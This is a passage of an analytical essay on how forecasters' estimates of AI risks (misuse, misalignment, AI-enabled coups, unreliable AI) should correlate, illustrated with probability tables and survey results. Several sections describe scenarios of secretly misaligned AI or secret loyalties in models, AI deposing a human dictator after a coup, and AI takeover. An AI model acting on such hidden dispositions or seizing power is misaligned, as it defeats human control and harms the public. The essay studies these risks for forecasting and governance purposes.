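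*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, examines how a few people could use powerful AI to seize power. One of the main risks it describes is exclusive access, in which a handful of executives or officials control AI abilities that nobody else has. They could hack into a country's military robots, or have AI design weapons without human engineers who might raise the alarm. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

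Suppose two people expect AI to become equally capable, but one expects companies to publish the weights of their best models and the other expects a government to restrict access to them. The first has reason to give a higher estimate of the risk that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI, and the second has reason to give a higher estimate of the risk that a small group will use it to seize power.

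### Several trusted holders

There are also options between one holder and everybody. As an invented example, suppose each holder of a dangerous system has a 2% chance of trying to seize power and a 0.2% chance of letting the system leak to someone who causes a catastrophe. The holders act independently, and a seizure succeeds only if more than half of them try.

| Number of holders | Seizure of power | Catastrophe after a leak |
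|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 1.0% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 18% |

Each extra holder makes a leak more likely and a seizure less likely, so the two risks oppose each other. But going from one holder to three removes most of the seizure risk and adds little leak risk. Someone who expects three holders can therefore reasonably give low estimates for both risks, while people who disagree about whether there will be one holder or a hundred should have very different estimates for both.

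The independence assumption matters because three officials who all owe their jobs to the same president are closer to one holder than to three. Forethought therefore wants developers to share dangerous capabilities with auditors, safety institutes and both the executive and the legislature, including members of all major parties. It would also vary access by capability. Help with political strategy could go to almost everyone, while hacking ability should go first to the people who secure critical systems. Military research should never be widely available, and several government bodies should oversee it.

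### Where the access link fails

Theft can raise both risks at once. Suppose a government reserves its strongest model for a few officials, and a thief copies the weights and sells them. Criminals now have the model, but the officials still have it and far more computing power to run it. If the thief instead keeps the copy secret, another small group gains exclusive access. Good security lowers both risks, so if people disagree mainly about security, those who give a higher estimate for one risk should also give a higher estimate for the other.

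Publishing the weights doesn't necessarily spread power evenly either. Forethought points out that many people can have access to a model while only a few have the computing power to get the best results from it. A released model might then help a terrorist, who needs only one good answer, without helping citizens match a government that can run millions of copies.

Wide access may even make some coups easier. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that hacking ability like that of Anthropic's Mythos will soon reach competing companies and eventually open models. Plotters would then need fewer people and less expertise to disrupt important infrastructure at a well-chosen moment. This is a reason to expect more attempts, but it is weaker evidence about whether the plotters could hold on to power against rivals with the same tools.

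A misuse disaster can also lead to concentrated power later. Bostrom expects that if people had destroyed several great cities with homemade bombs, the public would strongly support mass surveillance. Forethought lists catastrophes from AI misuse among the kinds of upheaval that could make coups more likely. Someone who expects a misuse disaster in the 2030s therefore has a reason to expect more concentrated power in the 2040s, even if tighter limits on access in the 2030s would have prevented the disaster.

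### One AGI project or several

The same tradeoff comes up in the debate over whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AGI. A single project would have no domestic rival to race against, could spend more on safety and might guard its weights better. But it would also know far more than any outsider about how to give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person. Nobody else could audit it reliably, and the government and army would depend on it for all their AI. Several comparable projects could use their systems to monitor one another's.

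In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought guesses that centralising would probably be bad because it would concentrate power, but calls this very uncertain. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a forum post that deliberately argues only one side, warns against centralised power but accepts that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain. Someone who expects a single project should therefore give a higher estimate for a seizure of power, and probably lower ones for misalignment and theft.

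Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a case in which AI progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI determines what happens next in the world. People who expect this should be less sure about misuse by the public, because the project's leaders would decide who else got the technology. The leaders might give power back by publishing their models, but that would be their choice.

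### Only one event can come first

An engineered plague could end human control of the future by leaving too few people to exercise it, and misaligned AI could end it by taking over. Only one of them can end it first, so their probabilities of being first can't add up to more than 100%.

To see how this affects estimates, we need the hazard of each event, which is the rate per year at which it happens, given that nothing has ended human control yet. Call the hazard of a misuse catastrophe h₁ and that of a misaligned takeover h₂, and assume both stay constant. The chance that neither has happened after T years is e^(−(h₁ + h₂)T). The chance that misuse ends human control within that time is

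P₁ = h₁ ÷ (h₁ + h₂) × (1 − e^(−(h₁ + h₂)T))

The bracket is the chance that either misuse or misalignment happens within T years, and the fraction is the share of those cases in which misuse comes first. For misalignment, the numerator is h₂ instead of h₁.

The table applies this to three imaginary forecasters over 50 years. The last two columns show what the same hazards would imply if neither event could prevent the other.

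| Forecaster | Hazard of misuse | Hazard of misalignment | Misuse first | Misalignment first | Misuse at all, if both can happen | Misalignment at all, if both can happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.2% | 0.05% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| M | 1% | 5% | 15.8% | 79% | 39% | 92% |
| N | 2% | 30% | 6% | 94% | 63% | almost 100% |

L's estimates are almost the same either way, because one unlikely event rarely happens in time to prevent another. Both of M's hazards are higher than L's, and so are both of M's estimates. N's hazard for misuse is twice M's, but N gives misuse a much lower chance of coming first. On N's figures, human control lasts about three years on average and misaligned AI ends it 15 times out of 16, so attacks that would have succeeded in year 20 never happen.

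N is consistent and doesn't think that more capable AI is less useful to terrorists, though an interviewer who asked only which catastrophe would come first could easily conclude otherwise. The interviewer should also ask how likely a misuse catastrophe would be if AI could never take over by itself. Demographers similarly calculate how many people would die of cancer if nobody died of heart disease.

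The two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities can't total more than 100%. Since M already assigns them 95%, hardly anyone can be above M on both. People can still have uniformly high estimates compared with a sceptical group, as M does compared with L, because L's estimates total far less than 100%. Exclusion therefore forces a large trade-off between the two estimates for people who think catastrophe almost certain, but little for people who think it unlikely.

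The probabilities of harms that can coexist can add up to more than 100%. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion doesn't rule out an epidemic the following year. MIT's panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 risks, which adds up to at least 180%. It also named competition between developers and the centralisation of power among its five most severe risks. Both can happen, because that competition can end with one company dominating the rest.

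### A coup followed by a takeover

It can be hard to say whether two outcomes exclude each other. Readers of *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post introducing Forethought's report, argued over whether a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover. One thought it would, because a successful coup would end the race that makes developers reckless.

Another agreed that the remaining risk would be lower, partly because the race within that country would be over and partly because a successful coup would be evidence that the AI systems were aligned. Systems that seized a country and handed it to the person who gave the orders were probably well aligned, so an AI takeover would have been unlikely anyway. But the same person thought that a coup *attempt* would make it easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotter would have to trust them, and couldn't ask people to monitor them because most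 people would oppose the plan.

A reply to this questioned the evidence, arguing that misaligned systems might leave a dictator in place for years while the dictator was useful to them. Forethought likewise expects that a coup using secretly misaligned AI might succeed at first, and that the AI would later take power for itself.

Suppose a general stages a coup in 2035 and his AI systems depose him in 2037. The coup is the first event to end ordinary human control, the AI takeover is the final outcome, and both are catastrophes that happened at some point. Someone could give very different estimates for an AI takeover depending on whether a survey asks which catastrophe comes first, which is the final outcome, or whether each ever happens. The estimates for a coup and a takeover compete only under the first two questions, because only one event can come first and only one can be the final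 outcome.

### A survey that asked which catastrophe had happened

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of different explanations (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Seventy-five answered.

There were five scenarios and an "other" option. In one, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, many AI systems learn to seek influence and eventually take it from humans. In a third, AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, while people gradually lose some of their say over the future. The last two were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

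The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". But the researchers disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of the researchers gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

People who answer a question like this assume a catastrophe has happened and estimate how likely each scenario is. If the scenarios are exclusive and cover everything, the answers must add up to 100%, so anyone who raises one must lower another. When six answers have a fixed total and vary by similar amounts, the average correlation between pairs is about −0.2 (−1 ÷ 5), whatever people believe about AI. When asked whether some scenarios went together, Clarke reported only weak correlations. These are close to what the format alone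 would produce, so they are little evidence against bundling.

Forecasters A and B, who disagreed only about capability, show what the format leaves out. B's estimates for misuse, misalignment and structural catastrophe were all higher than A's. If we treat the three as mutually exclusive and assume a catastrophe has happened, each forecaster would divide the probability among them as follows.

| Forecaster | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural |
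|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 13% | 69% |
| B | 19% | 31% | 50% |

B now looks less worried than A about structural harm, although B's overall estimate of it is more than twice as high. The format leaves out B's higher probability of a catastrophe, which is the main reason B's estimates are uniformly high. To study bundling, a researcher would have to multiply each person's shares by that person's probability of an AI catastrophe. The earlier tests don't have this problem because they suppose a *capability level*, and people can still say that every harm is unlikely at that level.

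The opposition was probably weaker than the arithmetic implies. The researchers tried to keep the scenarios apart, for example by excluding cases of war from misuse, but Clarke later said they overlapped. Respondents also skipped scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour. The average answers add up to between 100% and 115%, so most people seem to have treated their answers roughly as shares of a whole.

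Exclusion may partly explain one survey result. Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the scenario with a single hostile AI. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some of them may have come to think another catastrophe would probably happen first. Like N's estimate of misuse, their estimates could fall even if they found the scenario no less plausible in itself.

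### Systems that are too weak or too strong

Someone who expects weak AI has more reason to fear that hospitals and power companies will rely on systems that make stupid mistakes, while someone who expects very strong AI has more reason to fear a takeover. Suppose two people agree that if AI stays weak, the risk of a disaster caused by unreliable AI is 10% and the risk of a takeover is 0.1%. They also agree that if AI becomes strong, those risks are 1% and 15%. But one thinks the chance of strong AI is 10%, and the other thinks it is 80%.

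The first person's estimates are 9.1% for unreliable AI and 1.6% for a takeover. The second person's are 2.8% and 12%. Each person gives the higher estimate for one risk, although they agree about every conditional risk. If both assume strong AI, they give the same estimates, 1% for unreliable AI and 15% for a takeover.

Disagreement about capability is the whole reason that estimates for unreliable AI and for a takeover are negatively correlated. It pushes the estimates for misalignment and misuse together instead, and may hide a negative link between them. The first pair is therefore a useful check on anyone who says their high estimates come from a belief about capability. Given these conditional risks, no forecast of capability can put both estimates in that pair above about 6.3%. Someone who gives 9% to unreliable AI and 12% to a takeover must disagree about the conditional risks, perhaps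 because they expect institutions to use AI badly whatever it can do.

The risks of mistakes and takeover pull against each other less clearly if mistakes do most harm at moderate capability, when people trust a system with many decisions before it is ready for them. If two people disagree about whether AI will reach even that level, the one who thinks it will could then give higher estimates for both risks.

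One question in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Clarke and colleagues, covered both catastrophes caused by AI and catastrophes that AI could have prevented. A commenter noticed that its definition of an AI catastrophe included a nuclear war in 2050 that AGI would have prevented, had anyone built it in time. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so more clearly. Expecting faster progress should make someone worry more about AI itself and less about missing out on its protection, so their combined estimate may hardly change with their beliefs about capability.

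### Competitive pressure and the signs to expect

Some pairs of risk estimates should stay positively correlated even with capability held fixed. Bostrom describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch its AI before it is safe or give up the lead to someone more willing to take risks. That raises misalignment risk. A rushed company will probably also spend less time training its model to refuse harmful requests and securing its weights, which helps people who want to misuse the system. Someone who expects a fierce race should therefore raise their estimates of both misalignment and misuse risk at every level of capability.

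Competition could make seizures of power more or less likely. Military rivalry may push governments to deploy robots before anyone has checked their chain of command, and so end up with robots that obey one person. But if several companies have equally good AI, none of them has the overwhelming advantage that makes a coup easy.

The table shows the expected correlation between people's estimates of each pair of risks, first among people who disagree about AI capability and then among people who assume the same level of capability. None of the surveys described so far reports the second correlation, so the signs are predictions. The last column rates the support for the reason behind each prediction.

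| Pair | Sign across people | Sign with capability held fixed | Reason | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and misuse by whoever controls the system | Probably positive | Negative | Reliable AI is a better tool for a usurper | Plausible argument, with small-scale examples such as censorship |
| Misalignment and misuse by customers | Positive | Positive | An aligned model refuses more harmful requests | Fairly good for present models, doubtful for future ones |
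| Misuse by the many and seizure of power by the few | Probably positive | Negative if people disagree mainly about access, positive if mainly about security | Restriction moves the danger from many people to a few, and theft can give it to both | Plausible argument, untested |
| Misuse and misalignment, each as the first event to end human control | Positive when both are unlikely, negative when one is nearly certain | The same | Only one event can come first | Certain as arithmetic, but nobody knows the hazards |
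| Any two harms that can coexist, such as a cyberattack and an epidemic | Positive | Positive or near zero | Neither prevents the other, and both may depend on the same safeguards | Good for the absence of a ceiling, weak for the sign |
| Unreliable AI and takeover by very capable AI | Negative | Near zero | Capability lowers one risk and raises the other | Moderate, because mistakes may peak at middling capability |
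| Competitive pressure and misuse | Positive | Positive | Hurried developers neglect security and safeguards | Plausible argument, little measurement |
| Competitive pressure and misalignment | Positive | Positive | Hurried developers test less before release | Plausible argument, little measurement |
| Competitive pressure and seizure of power by the few | Probably positive | Unclear | Armies may rush to automate, but equal rivals restrain one another | Weak, with arguments on both sides |
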